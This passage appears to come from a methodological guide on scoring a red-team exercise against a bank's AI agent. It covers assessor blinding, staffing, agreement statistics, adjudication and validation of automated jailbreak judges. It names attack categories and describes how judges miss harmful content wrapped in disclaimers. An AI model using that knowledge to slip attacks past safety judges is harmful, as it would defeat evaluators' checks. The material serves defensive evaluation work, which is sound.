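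Hróbjartsson's group published a similar comparison in 2013 for outcomes rated on a scale, such as the severity of an illness. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports that the comparison found an exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.40.

A much larger study, MetaBLIND, found no such effect on average. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials within each of 142 meta-analyses, which pool trials of similar treatments. The analysis of outcome assessors used 397 of the 1,153 trials, about half with blinded assessors, and covered only outcomes that require judgement. The average ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. Outcomes that left more to the assessor's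 judgement showed no clear sign of greater bias.

The studies differ mainly in what they compared. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two sets of scores from the same trials, so differences between trials could not produce the result. MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which can differ in many ways besides blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest, for example, that trials run under everyday conditions may use blinding less and find smaller benefits, which would cancel out some of the exaggeration. Misclassifying some trials as blinded or unblinded would also move the ratio towards 1. However, few trials use both kinds of assessors, so those Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied may not be typical.

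The results are also less contradictory than their averages suggest, because an average exaggeration between 4% and 14% fits both intervals. Averages can hide large biases in individual trials. The ratios in the 2012 study ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. An assessor may introduce anything from no bias to a lot, depending on how much they want the treatment to work.

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, later combined the available research. Comparisons within the same trials gave a ratio of 0.86, and unadjusted comparisons between trials gave 0.82, so the type of comparison does not fully explain the disagreement. The only estimate adjusted for other differences between trials was 1.04, but it came from a single study of 397 trials, and both figures match those in MetaBLIND. Pitre and colleagues have moderate confidence in the within-trial result, low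 confidence in the unadjusted between-trial result and very low confidence in the adjusted one. A modest average exaggeration therefore seems more likely than either 36% or none.

Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding where it is feasible, and the bank should follow that advice because hiding a few fields takes little effort. Blinding will probably help most with severity ratings and doubtful disclosures, since an assessor's hopes can do little to change how a ledger entry is scored. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against blinding only a small sample to check the remaining scores, because such samples are too small to detect the bias. They also warn against using their average as a correction factor.

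Hiding from assessors whether a log comes from before or after the repair takes some planning, because every log in the second round comes from the repaired agent. Exercise control can mix in 100 logs from the first round, with names and dates changed, and give each of these to assessors who have not already scored it.

### How many assessors the bank needs

Reading 1,000 attempts at six minutes each takes 100 hours, and scoring 200 of them a second time adds 20. If assessors can score for six hours a day, each has 12 hours over a two-day exercise, so finishing by the end of the second day takes ten assessors.

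| Plan | Scoring hours | Assessors | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, every attempt once and 200 twice | 120 | 10 | 2 |
| Live, every attempt twice | 200 | 17 | 2 |
| Live, a random 300 once and 60 of them twice | 36 | 3 | 2 |
| Later, every attempt once and 200 twice | 120 | 4 | 5 |
| Later, every attempt twice | 200 | 4 | 9 |

Live scoring needs at least ten assessors, and even that assumes that logs arrive evenly and nobody falls ill. If one assessor drops out, 120 readings remain undone. The 120 Russian logs take 12 hours to read once, so if only one assessor reads Russian, that person would spend both days on them and nobody could check the scores. Larger teams also need more training time in total, because each assessor spends seven hours on the 30 practice logs and 40 test logs. That comes to 70 hours for ten assessors and 28 for four.

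Sampling reduces the work but leaves some attempts unread. A random sample of 300 logs would contain about 270 valid attempts and 13 or 14 successes. The bank could estimate the success rate only as between roughly 3% and 8%. If the 1,000 attempts included a single critical success, the sample would miss it 70% of the time. This is a serious drawback for a bank that plans to block the release after one such success.

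A sample also has to cover each kind of attack and each language. Wan and colleagues hand-labelled responses to only one of their two attacks, so they could not measure how well the automated judges agreed with a human on the other. In *Anecdoctoring*, where the checks had better coverage, people read 200 outputs (10% of the total), with 25 from each combination of language and location for each of two model families.

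The bank can improve its estimate by reading every suspicious log and sampling the rest. Suppose a simple search finds 150 logs in which the ledger changed or a reply matched another customer's record. Assessors read all of these and a random 150 of the remaining 850, which takes 30 hours. If they find 40 successes in the suspicious group and one in the random sample, that one counts as about 5.7, because each sampled log represents about 5.7 of the 850. The estimated total is about 46, but one more success in the sample would raise it to about 51.

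If the bank can wait, scoring after the exercise is the better way to use fewer assessors. Four assessors can read every log and score every attempt twice in nine working days. The engineers can start repairs from the red team's notes the morning after the exercise, without waiting for the final rate, as long as they work on a copy of the agent and don't change the evidence record.

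## Measuring agreement and settling disputes

Two of the bank's assessors score each attempt without seeing each other's answers, and the pairings vary. Exercise control can therefore measure how often assessors agree, which helps readers decide how far to trust the success rate. It can also identify the attempts that need an adjudicator's decision.

### Agreement between two assessors

Suppose assessors A and B have both scored the same 200 valid attempts from the second afternoon. By then the attackers had found their best methods, so successes are more common among these attempts than in the exercise as a whole.

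| | B: success | B: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: success | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: failure | 6 | 164 | 170 |
| Total | 26 | 174 | 200 |

A and B agree on 184 of the 200 attempts, or 92%. This percentage agreement is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. A scores 15% of the attempts as successes and B scores 13%. If both scored at random in those proportions, they would agree on a success 1.95% of the time (0.15 × 0.13) and on a failure 73.95% of the time (0.85 × 0.87), or 75.9% in total.

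Cohen's kappa, the usual form of kappa for two scorers, removes this chance agreement:

κ = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e) = (0.92 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759) = 0.67

Here *P*o is the observed agreement and *P*e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The bank cares most about successes, so it should also calculate agreement on those alone. A recorded 30 successes and B recorded 26. The other assessor agreed with 40 of these 56 scores, or 71%. The same calculation for failures gives 95%.

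With 200 attempts, these figures are still imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.52 to 0.82. A alone saw a success ten times and B alone six times, but this doesn't prove that A is more lenient, because two equally lenient assessors would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time.

The success rate depends heavily on the 16 disputed attempts. It is 10% if adjudicators reject all of them and 18% if they uphold all of them. If they uphold five, the bank has 25 successes and a rate of 12.5%.

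### When successes are rare

Over the whole exercise, 45 of the 900 valid attempts succeeded. Someone who scored every log as a failure without reading it would match the reference labels 95% of the time. Kappa would be 0, because the agreement expected by chance is also 95%.

A real scorer can come close to this. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI Moderation missed 35 of the 48 successes and added 45 false ones. It still matched the human scorer on 960 of 1,040 responses, the same percentage as A and B:

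| Pair | Percentage agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Agreement on successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 92% | 76% | 0.67 | 71% |
| Human scorer and OpenAI Moderation | 92% | 90% | 0.21 | 25% |

Kappa has a weakness of its own, because it falls as successes become rare even if the assessors are equally careful. Suppose two assessors each recognise 90% of successes, count 3% of failures as successes and make their mistakes independently:

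| Share of attempts that truly succeed | Percentage agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 0.76 |
| 20% | 92% | 0.75 |
| 5% | 94% | 0.53 |

Assessors who reach a kappa of 0.76 on a qualifying test, where half the logs are successes, could therefore drop to 0.53 in the exercise without becoming less accurate. The bank should not apply the same minimum kappa to the test and the exercise.

Some researchers simplify the calculation by assuming a fixed level of chance agreement. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that the researchers agreed with an automated judge on 91% of 80 responses, and calculates a kappa of 0.82 by assuming 50% chance agreement. This may suit their sample, because they chose prompts on which the judge had given two models opposite scores, so roughly half its scores were probably positive. For A and B, the same assumption would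 raise kappa from 0.67 to 0.84. The bank can prevent such confusion by publishing the four counts, so that readers can calculate any of these statistics.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a comparison of six methods for scoring attacks, warns that overall agreement can hide systematic errors in particular subsets. Suppose 24 of the 200 attempts are in Russian and eight of the 16 disputes concern them. A and B then agree on 67% of the Russian logs and 95% of the others. If the bank saw only the overall figure of 92%, it would have no reason to look for another Russian reader.

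### Several assessors and ratings on a scale

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two scorers. Fleiss's kappa applies the same formula to three or more, averaging agreement over all of them. *JailMeter* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating attacks on language models, used Fleiss's kappa to check three annotators on 100 responses and took their high agreement as confirmation that its criterion was objective. But agreement shows only that scores are consistent, not that they measure what they are meant to measure.

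Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*o / *D*e

*D*o is the observed disagreement and *D*e the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the scores among the attempts. A and B disagree on 8% of attempts, and shuffling their 400 scores would produce disagreement on 24.1%, so alpha is also 0.67.

Alpha is more useful than kappa when not every assessor scores every attempt. The bank's four assessors form six pairs, and only one pair scores each attempt. Alpha can combine all these scores in one figure. It can also account for how far apart two severity ratings are. One common version squares the distance between the ratings, so a disagreement between "minor" and "critical", three levels apart, counts nine times as much as one between "minor" and "moderate", one level apart.

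### How well people agree in published studies

An early and influential measurement comes from Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers, who rated their own success from 0 to 4. Three freelance reviewers also rated a random 1,000 of these attacks, half on each of two models, for how well the attacker had made the AI "say something bad". Agreement between the attacker and the three reviewers, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as a success and the rest as failures, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own ratings.

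The increase from 0.49 to 0.55 suggests that attackers judge their own work somewhat differently than outsiders do, but it does not show who is right. Low agreement was predictable because Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined. The reviewers also shared a chat channel where they could exchange examples and questions. If they discussed transcripts before scoring them, their independent agreement was even lower.

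*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested a Google model for violations of a written content policy. Two annotators rated each of 8,360 dialogues on a four-point scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken". Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 for a simple yes or no.

Two newer studies found higher agreement. In *Anecdoctoring*, the 2025 study of attempts to obtain disinformation, two people and an automated judge scored each sample from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success. In Timm, Struppek and colleagues' *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), five members of the red team at FAR.AI, which tests AI safeguards, labelled 600 attempts to get help with weapons or cyberattacks. A second member independently labelled a fifth of them.

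| Study | Scorers compared | Kappa or alpha, yes/no scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Three reviewers | 0.55 |
| Weidinger and colleagues | All annotators | 0.47 |
| *Anecdoctoring*, US sample | Two people and an automated judge | 0.96 |
| *Anecdoctoring*, Indian sample | Two people and an automated judge | 0.65 |
| Timm and colleagues | Two red-team members | 0.80 |

The strict reviewer in *Anecdoctoring* accounts for the low Indian figure. Because the other reviewer always matched the judge, including the judge made the human reviewers seem to agree more than they did. With the same estimate of chance agreement, the two human reviewers alone would have a kappa of about 0.48. Lowering the cutoff from 4 to 3 raised the three-way kappa to 0.985, so the strict reviewer had apparently given many 3s where the others gave 4s. But a 3 on this scale means a neutral or unobjectionable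 output, so an organiser who chose the lower cutoff for its high kappa would be counting harmless outputs as successful attacks.

Timm and colleagues used a much more detailed rule than Ganguli and colleagues, which probably helped. They also scored different material, and about 43% of their attempts were successes, a share that makes a high kappa more likely. Descriptions such as "good agreement" are even less comparable across papers. Ganguli and colleagues call values from 0.32 to 0.55 "poor to fair", while Weidinger and colleagues call 0.47 and 0.50 "reasonable".

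### Four causes of disagreement

A kappa of 0.67 doesn't tell the bank what to fix. Two assessors may disagree because one of them made a slip, the rule is unclear, one lacks some knowledge or they hold different values. Each cause needs a different remedy:

| Cause | Example at the bank | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A reads the ledger line for the previous attempt | A looks again and corrects the score |
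| Unclear rule | The agent reveals the address of someone who closed their account last year | Exercise control amends the rule and has similar attempts rescored |
| Missing knowledge | B doesn't know that a ledger code stands for a payment | An engineer explains the code before B rescores |
| Differing values | A considers a leaked payment to a fertility clinic minor, and B considers it serious | The adjudicator applies the rule and records the objection |

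When two assessors disagree, exercise control can look for the cause by asking each of them which facts they relied on and which passage of the rule they applied. If they name different facts, one of them probably made a slip or lacked some knowledge. If they name the same facts but read the passage differently, the rule is unclear. If they agree on the facts and on what the rule says, but one thinks the result is wrong, they differ in values.

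Even in careful studies, assessors mislabel responses more often than one might expect. Timm and colleagues re-examined 84 responses on which a human label differed from an automated judge's score. Reviewers who saw only the request and the response reversed 18 of the 84 human labels. Some of these were probably borderline cases rather than careless mistakes, but a single human label is still a weak standard for difficult attempts.

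Nobody rechecked the 516 responses on which the label and the judge had agreed. This made the judge look better, because changing labels only where the two disagreed could not lower their agreement, which rose from 86% to 89%. At the bank, adjudicators who read only disputed attempts would likewise miss every error that A and B share. Exercise control can mix 20 agreed attempts with the 16 disputed ones and withhold the earlier scores. If the adjudicators reverse several of the agreed scores, the assessors need to reread a larger sample.

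Unclear rules caused some of the disagreement in Weidinger and colleagues' study. Annotators differed over whether a fictional story with harmful stereotypes broke the policy. Some also excused the model if it had first behaved well and the attacker then tricked it into a harmful reply. Careful reading can't settle such questions unless the rule addresses them. Timm and colleagues first had all five labellers score the same ten examples, then discussed the differences and refined their instructions. Under the final version, for example, an attempt counts as a failure if the attacker asks for a program to overload a website and gets a page that steals passwords. The page is harmful but doesn't serve the attacker's goal.

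A change to the rule can also affect attempts on which the assessors agreed. If five of the bank's 16 disputes concern closed accounts, a new sentence in the rule may settle all five. But A and B may both have ignored closed accounts in other logs, so exercise control has to search for those logs as well.

Adding more assessors' votes doesn't help if those assessors lack the knowledge to judge the output. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their workers could judge instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine, and they suggest letting workers flag attacks that require expertise. The bank could add a "cannot judge" option to the scoring sheet, so that an assessor who doesn't understand a fraud filter doesn't have to guess.

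### Disagreements about values

Better instructions would not remove every disagreement about harm. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnic groups to rate the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for careless work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the usual three to five.

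An in-house safety expert had also labelled each conversation, and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In 30% of all conversations the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. Careless errors alone would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided pattern. The experts may have known the company's policy better, or the public may have found the conversations more acceptable. The data cannot show which explanation is right, but they show that replacing experts with a public majority could lower a success rate considerably.

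Agreement within ethnic groups also varied, although the ranking depended on the statistic. Latino raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, while White raters agreed most when Aroyo and colleagues counted how many people chose the most popular answer. Each group had only 13 to 25 people, and Aroyo and colleagues caution that they cannot yet fully separate sincere disagreement from errors or poor task design.

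Weidinger and colleagues tested whether people judge attacks on their own group differently. For hate speech, annotators who belonged to the targeted group found a violation in 50% of cases, and outsiders did in 41%. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference small enough to be chance. The combined figures are unreliable because Weidinger and colleagues give the outsiders' rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another, and neither is consistent with a rate of 41% for both kinds of content.

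Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. They may recognise insults that others miss, or they may have a different view of what is acceptable. If others missed the insult, an outsider might change the score after an explanation. If the difference is about what is acceptable, the organiser has to decide whose judgement the rule should follow and say so in the report.

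Assessors' values affect severity ratings more than the bank's success rate, because the rule for success refers to payments and customer records. Under the bank's severity scale, disclosing a single payment to a fertility clinic is minor. An assessor who calls it serious may understand the scale and think it is wrong. The adjudicator should still apply the scale so that similar attempts get the same rating, and pass the objection to whoever will revise the scale.

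### Majority vote, a third assessor or a panel

Majority voting works well against slips. At the earlier error rates, a single assessor recognises 90% of successes, and a majority of three recognises 97%. The share of failures wrongly counted as successes drops from 3% to about 0.3%, or from 26 to about two of the bank's 855 failed attempts.

These gains depend on the three assessors making independent mistakes. A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. If 50 of the 104 raters in Aroyo and colleagues' study call a conversation unsafe, the label is still "safe".

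The bank can get the result of a three-person vote without having three people read every log. If two assessors agree, a third cannot change the majority, so only disputed attempts need another reading. At the assumed error rates, about 58 of the 900 valid attempts would be disputed, and reading them would take less than six hours. About eight of those 58 would be real successes, so an adjudicator who tried to be fair by ruling for each side half the time would add about 21 false successes.

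Weidinger and colleagues gave their third person, the arbitrator, more information. Both annotators had to explain their ratings in writing. If the ratings were at least two steps apart, the arbitrator read the dialogue and both explanations, then added a rating and an explanation. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings. They found that arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of just picking a side, but they did not test whether arbitrators made better decisions with the explanations than with the dialogue alone.

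The two-step threshold would not suit the bank. "Probably broken" and "probably not broken" are only one step apart, so two assessors could disagree on whether the attack had succeeded without an adjudicator reviewing it. Because the bank reports a success rate, it should send every split between success and failure to an adjudicator, however uncertain both assessors were.

A panel costs more than a single adjudicator but can combine different kinds of knowledge. If a reply contains a customer's name in Cyrillic and a ledger code that may mean a refund, a Russian reader and a payments auditor can interpret it together when neither could alone. A single adjudicator is enough for a dispute over a misread ledger line.

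### What clinical endpoint committees show

Medicine has long used panels to settle individual cases. In a large clinical trial, doctors at many hospitals report events such as heart attacks, and an endpoint committee decides which reports meet the trial's definition.

The protocol for *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)* provides for separate committees for heart disease, strokes and related conditions, and major bleeding. Staff collect the records and redact them to hide the treatment. Two reviewers discuss each case and, if they cannot agree, reach a final decision with the chair. The committee in *Study design and rationale of Influence of Cilostazol-based triple anti-platelet therapy* consisted of cardiologists who took no part in the trial. At the start, they set the minimum evidence needed for a decision and the steps for classifying an event. The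 bank can copy the redaction, the separate specialists and the minimum evidence requirement.

Committees confirm some events much more often than others. In seven trials covered by *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, committees confirmed 88% to 99% of the deaths that hospitals had attributed to cardiovascular disease, but only 62% to 88% of the hospital admissions for heart failure. Judging causes can be even harder. According to *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, adjudicators and local doctors in one trial agreed only 54% of the time on whether a treatment had caused a serious adverse event. The bank should expect more disputes over disclosures and severity than over payments, and assign its adjudicators' time accordingly.

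An adjudication committee can change many individual decisions without changing a trial's conclusion. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process* analysed a trial of blood pressure treatment in which doctors reported events for 2,443 patients. The committee confirmed 2,077 of these (85%), and a database search added 48, but the estimated reduction in risk moved only from 8% to 9%. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* cites a 2016 review of 47 trials, which found that results from committees and local doctors did not differ on average (combined ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04).

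Those trials compared two groups of patients, and errors that affect both groups equally largely cancel out. The same would be true when the bank compared its agent before and after a repair, provided assessors made similar errors in both rounds. Errors don't cancel out in an absolute success rate. If 15% of the reported successes are false, a true rate of 5% appears as about 5.9%.

Adjudication may matter more when the people who first report the events are not blinded. Committees can also affect the two groups unequally. *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* examines a comparison of the heart drugs ticagrelor and clopidogrel. It lists 936 disagreements between the central adjudicators and the hospitals, 31% of them major. Of the adjudication decisions that favoured one drug in the main result, it counts about two thirds in favour of ticagrelor. This imbalance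 alone does not prove bias, since the hospitals could have made more mistakes in one group. It is still a good reason for the bank to publish its success rates before and after adjudication for each version of the agent.

### Discussion and deference

When two people discuss a case, one may persuade the other with evidence or simply by being more senior, and the final score doesn't show which happened. For example, if a junior privacy specialist disagrees with a former bank director about an address, but gives way because the director "has seen hundreds of these", the panel loses the privacy expertise the bank hired her for.

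Exercise control should calculate kappa from the scores that assessors saved before any discussion, because agreement after a successful discussion is 100% by definition. In their review of 76 papers, Wan and colleagues could not report how often two people working independently would have disagreed, because one author classified each paper and both then checked the results together.

An expert who sees that a colleague has labeled a conversation "unsafe" may look for reasons to confirm the label. This bias could have affected Aroyo and colleagues' study, in which one expert gave each conversation a safety label and a pool of five then verified it. The blind review by Timm and colleagues is less open to this bias because the reviewers did not see the earlier labels and so could not defer to them.

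A few rules can limit deference during a panel discussion. The most junior member speaks first, and each speaker cites a line in the log or a passage in the rule. Members then write down their final scores separately, and anyone who has changed a score names the evidence that prompted it. The chair gives an opinion last.

Exercise control can also record which assessor gives up their score in each dispute. If B does so in 12 of the 16 disputes with A, she may have made more mistakes, or she may be deferring to A. To find out which, exercise control can include some attempts with reference labels in the discussions. If B gives up correct scores on these, A is persuading her for reasons other than being right, and the two should stop settling disputes together.

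### Appeals and recorded dissent

The red team or the bank may want to challenge a score that the assessors agreed on. A red-teamer might point out a hidden disclosure that both assessors missed. The bank's engineers might show that a supposed refund was an automatic correction unrelated to the attack. Such appeals can expose mistakes that comparing the assessors' scores would not.

Anyone appealing a score should cite evidence in the record or a passage of the rule by a fixed deadline, such as three working days after the scores are released. The launch date and a red-teamer's bonus are not grounds for appeal. Exercise control passes the attempt to an adjudicator who has not scored it, without revealing which side appealed. If the appeal challenges an adjudicator's ruling, a different adjudicator decides it.

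Even impartial adjudicators can produce a biased result if one side appeals more often. Suppose the bank appeals against all 25 successes in the batch of 200, the red team appeals against nothing, and the adjudicators wrongly reverse 10% of correct scores. If all 25 were correct, the appeals remove two or three real successes, and the rate drops from 12.5% to about 11.2%. Nobody has looked for missed successes that would raise it again. To reduce this imbalance, exercise control can require specific evidence for each appeal and have adjudicators reread a random sample of failures in the same sitting. The report should state how many appeals each side made and won, and what the success rate would have been without the appeals.

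Some disagreements will remain after the last stage. An assessor who still disagrees with a ruling should be able to add a short dissent that names the attempt, the preferred score and the reason. The ruling decides how the attempt counts, and the dissent stays in the record. For the batch of 200, the bank could report 25 successes and state that assessors dissented on two of them. Without those two, the rate would fall from 12.5% to 11.5%.

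A dissent can be more useful to the engineers than the panel's ruling. If the panel rejects an attempt that revealed only card digits, a dissenting assessor could note that the bank's telephone staff accept those digits as proof of identity. The attempt still wouldn't count as a success, but the bank would know to check what proof its staff ask for.

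## Using automated judges under human assessors

Scoring every attempt twice takes the bank's assessors 200 hours. An automated judge can score the same 1,000 logs in minutes, and can do it again whenever the engineers change the agent. But the bank needs to know how often the judge is wrong and in which direction, so people still have to read some of the logs.

### How judges score an attempt

The simplest judge searches a log for fixed text. It could look for disclosures by comparing each reply with the list of test customers and flagging any match. This takes almost no computing power and always gives the same result for the same log. But it misses "twelve Mill Lane" if the database has "12 Mill Lane", and it flags an address even if the attacker typed it first.

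A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. It gives each reply a score, such as a 0.7 probability of a disclosure, and flags replies that score above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more successful attacks but also causes more false alarms. Classifiers can recognise wording that no list contains, but they often fail on replies unlike their training examples.

A language-model judge receives a prompt containing the scoring rule, the attack and the reply, and writes a verdict. The bank can change the scoring rule by editing the prompt. But small changes in the prompt can alter the verdict, and the same log may get different verdicts on different runs.

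According to *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026), early versions of PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for automated red teaming, searched the output for a password or the word "Sorry". Language-model judges, added later, could handle more complex attacks, but they flagged some off-topic replies as harmful and missed harmful content surrounded by disclaimers and polite words.

### What to automate

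In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed the guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a program can score easily. Evaluators should therefore decide explicitly whether to automate, validate the scores against human judgement on a representative sample, and keep the automated judge's logs. They may also want to use several automated judges.

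The guide mainly covers tests of what models can do and explicitly excludes red teaming and tests of agents, so the bank cannot cite it as a standard for its exercise. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network plans more guidance, particularly on agents.

The advice on validation still makes sense for red teaming, though a representative sample is harder to get. Attackers look for replies that nobody expected, so a sample from the first morning may contain none of the tricks they discover on the second afternoon. The bank should therefore sample from the whole exercise. If it adjusts the judge's prompt to fit some labelled logs, it should measure the judge's errors on other logs.

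People should keep the decisions that depend on the purpose of the exercise or on evidence outside the agent's log. They should write the scoring rule, set the reference labels, rate severity and settle disputes. They should also decide whether an attempt was valid, because a judge that reads only the log has no evidence, for example, that the attacker got a password by telephone. A person should confirm every critical success, since a single one can block the release.

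### Changing only the judge

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much results depend on the judge by keeping everything else the same. They used Garak, a popular open-source scanner that sends a model many known attacks and reports a success rate for each type. They ran 25 types of attack on three models, with up to 100 prompts per type in each of three runs, and collected about 23,000 replies.

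Two automated judges scored the same replies. One was Garak's default judge for each type of attack, usually a fixed rule such as a text search. The other was the language model Grok-4.1 with a general prompt. They disagreed on more than 5% of replies for 22 of the 25 attack types, and on more than half of replies for six of those types.

To estimate which judge was more accurate, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, score the replies for those 22 types without seeing the earlier verdicts. The default judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time, but the figures varied widely:

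| Type of attack | Default judge agrees with GPT-5.2 | Grok-4.1 agrees with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2% | 94% |
| MalwareGen | 21% | 95% |
| Leak Replay | 88% | 79% |
| Encoding | 72% | 74% |
| XSS | 64% | 73% |
| Topic | 51% | 60% |

A majority vote of three language models scored 88%, slightly below Grok-4.1 alone. The default judge for "Misleading" was wrong in nearly every case, but for four types, including "Leak Replay", the default judge did better than Grok-4.1. The bank should therefore choose a judge for each outcome, perhaps a ledger query for refunds and a language model for disclosures.

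Depending on the judge, the success rate for a type of attack could be up to 33 percentage points higher or lower. The least certain types were Encoding (disguising text in a code), Topic (drawing the model into controversial subjects) and XSS (attacks through web pages). These ranges are closer to a worst case than a typical error, because the appendix sets their width to the share of replies on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed, and false successes and missed successes partly cancel out in a success rate. By that method, the range for Topic would be about 40 points either way, so the stated maximum of 33 is uncertain.

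The 89% figure also measures agreement between two language models, which may make the same mistakes. To check GPT-5.2, the first author labelled 200 replies and agreed with it on 93% of them. GPT-5.2 had wrongly counted ten attacks as successes and missed four. Several of these errors were in Encoding and Topic, two of the three least certain types, so GPT-5.2 was a doubtful reference for them. The finding that success rates depend on the judge does not rely on GPT-5.2, because the first two judges disagreed with each other.

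### How Microsoft tests its scorers

Testing a judge on replies with known labels easily reveals one that is wrong 98% of the time. For the PyRIT toolkit, members of Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside experts wrote and graded several hundred examples. PyRIT runs a judge on these examples and compares its scores with the human grades. For yes-or-no judges, its results include accuracy and F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of successes the judge finds. For judges that use a scale, it calculates the average distance from the human grade.

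PyRIT also computes an identifying code from the judge's settings, including its model, prompt, scoring criteria and temperature, which controls randomness. If someone changes one of these settings, the code changes and the old test results no longer apply. PyRIT repeats the test when the labelled examples or the definition of a harm get a new version, too. The bank can do the same by storing the judge's code with every score.

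An automated judge needs to be tested again when its underlying model changes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that the original validation of StrongREJECT, a published judge, does not automatically hold after someone replaces its model. The model's identifying code may not reveal a change, because a provider can update a model without renaming it. To detect such updates, the bank can have the judge rescore the same 50 logs at the start and end of scoring. The paper also recommends repeating verdicts and changing details that should not matter, such as formatting.

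Even a well-tested judge may fail on the bank's logs. Several hundred examples spread over many kinds of harm leave few for each kind, and an agent that pays refunds produces different evidence than a chatbot does.

A judge's errors are harder to repair when the judge also guides the attack. In PyRIT, a positive verdict ends an attack that runs over several messages. If the verdict is wrong, the attack stops before it could succeed, and rescoring can't show whether it would have. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* advises using a different judge for the final score where possible. The bank's human red-teamers can continue after a wrong verdict, but the advice would matter if the bank added automated attackers.

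### A two-stage check of 1,000 attempts

Suppose the bank tests a weaker version of its agent and collects 1,000 valid attempts. The judge flags 180 (18%) as successes. Exercise control randomly selects 100 flagged and 200 unflagged attempts, mixes them and hides the judge's verdicts. Two assessors score each attempt, and an adjudicator settles their disagreements.

| Judge's verdict | Attempts | Checked | Successes found | Estimated successes |
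|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 100 | 51 | 180 × 0.51 = 91.8 |
| Not flagged | 820 | 200 | 8 | 820 × 0.04 = 32.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 59 | 124.6 |

The estimated success rate is 12.5%. Dividing 59 by 300 would give 19.7%, which is far too high because flagged attempts make up a third of the sample but only 18% of the exercise.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a general method that, for a yes-or-no judge, reduces to this:

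Estimated rate = (1/*N*) × [Σ*X*ᵢ + Σ(*Y*ᵢ − *X*ᵢ)/*π*ᵢ]

*N* is the number of attempts, and *X*ᵢ is 1 if the judge flagged attempt *i* and 0 if not. *Y*ᵢ is the assessors' score, and *π*ᵢ is the chance that exercise control selected the attempt for checking. The second sum covers only the checked attempts. At the bank, the second sum subtracts 88.2 false flags from the judge's 180 flags and adds 32.8 missed successes, which again gives 124.6.

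The estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, because exercise control knows each attempt's chance of selection. A poor judge only makes the estimate less precise. Kim contrasts this with the common practice of checking a judge on a human-scored sample and then reporting only the judge's results.

For the number of successes among these 1,000 attempts, the standard error is

√Σ[*N*ₕ² × (1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ) × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/(*n*ₕ − 1)] ≈ √(36 + 98) ≈ 11.6

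Here *h* stands for each of the two groups, *N*ₕ is the group's size, *n*ₕ is the number of attempts checked and *p*ₕ is the share of checked attempts that succeeded. The 95% interval runs from about 102 to 147 successes, or 10.2% to 14.7%. The interval for how often such attacks on the bank would succeed in future is wider, about 9.4% to 15.5%, because another 1,000 attempts would contain a different number of successes by chance.

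Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where each success found stands for 4.1 attempts, compared with 1.8 in the flagged group. The split of 100 and 200 gives nearly the most precise estimate possible with 300 checks.

Scoring 300 attempts twice takes 60 hours instead of 200. Without the judge, the bank would need a random sample of about 450 attempts for the same precision, so the judge saves a third of the reading. The judge's scores explain about 30% of the variation in human scores, and a better judge would save more. In one of Kim's examples, the judge's scores explain 70% of the variation, and 65 human ratings combined with 2,000 automated ones are as precise as 200 human ratings alone.

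Kim also recommends more human checks where the judge predicts human scores poorly. In an example with two groups of 500 items, a good split needed 94 human ratings to reach the same precision as a bad split with 195. If the bank's judge is reliable in English but not in Russian, assessors should check a larger share of the Russian logs.

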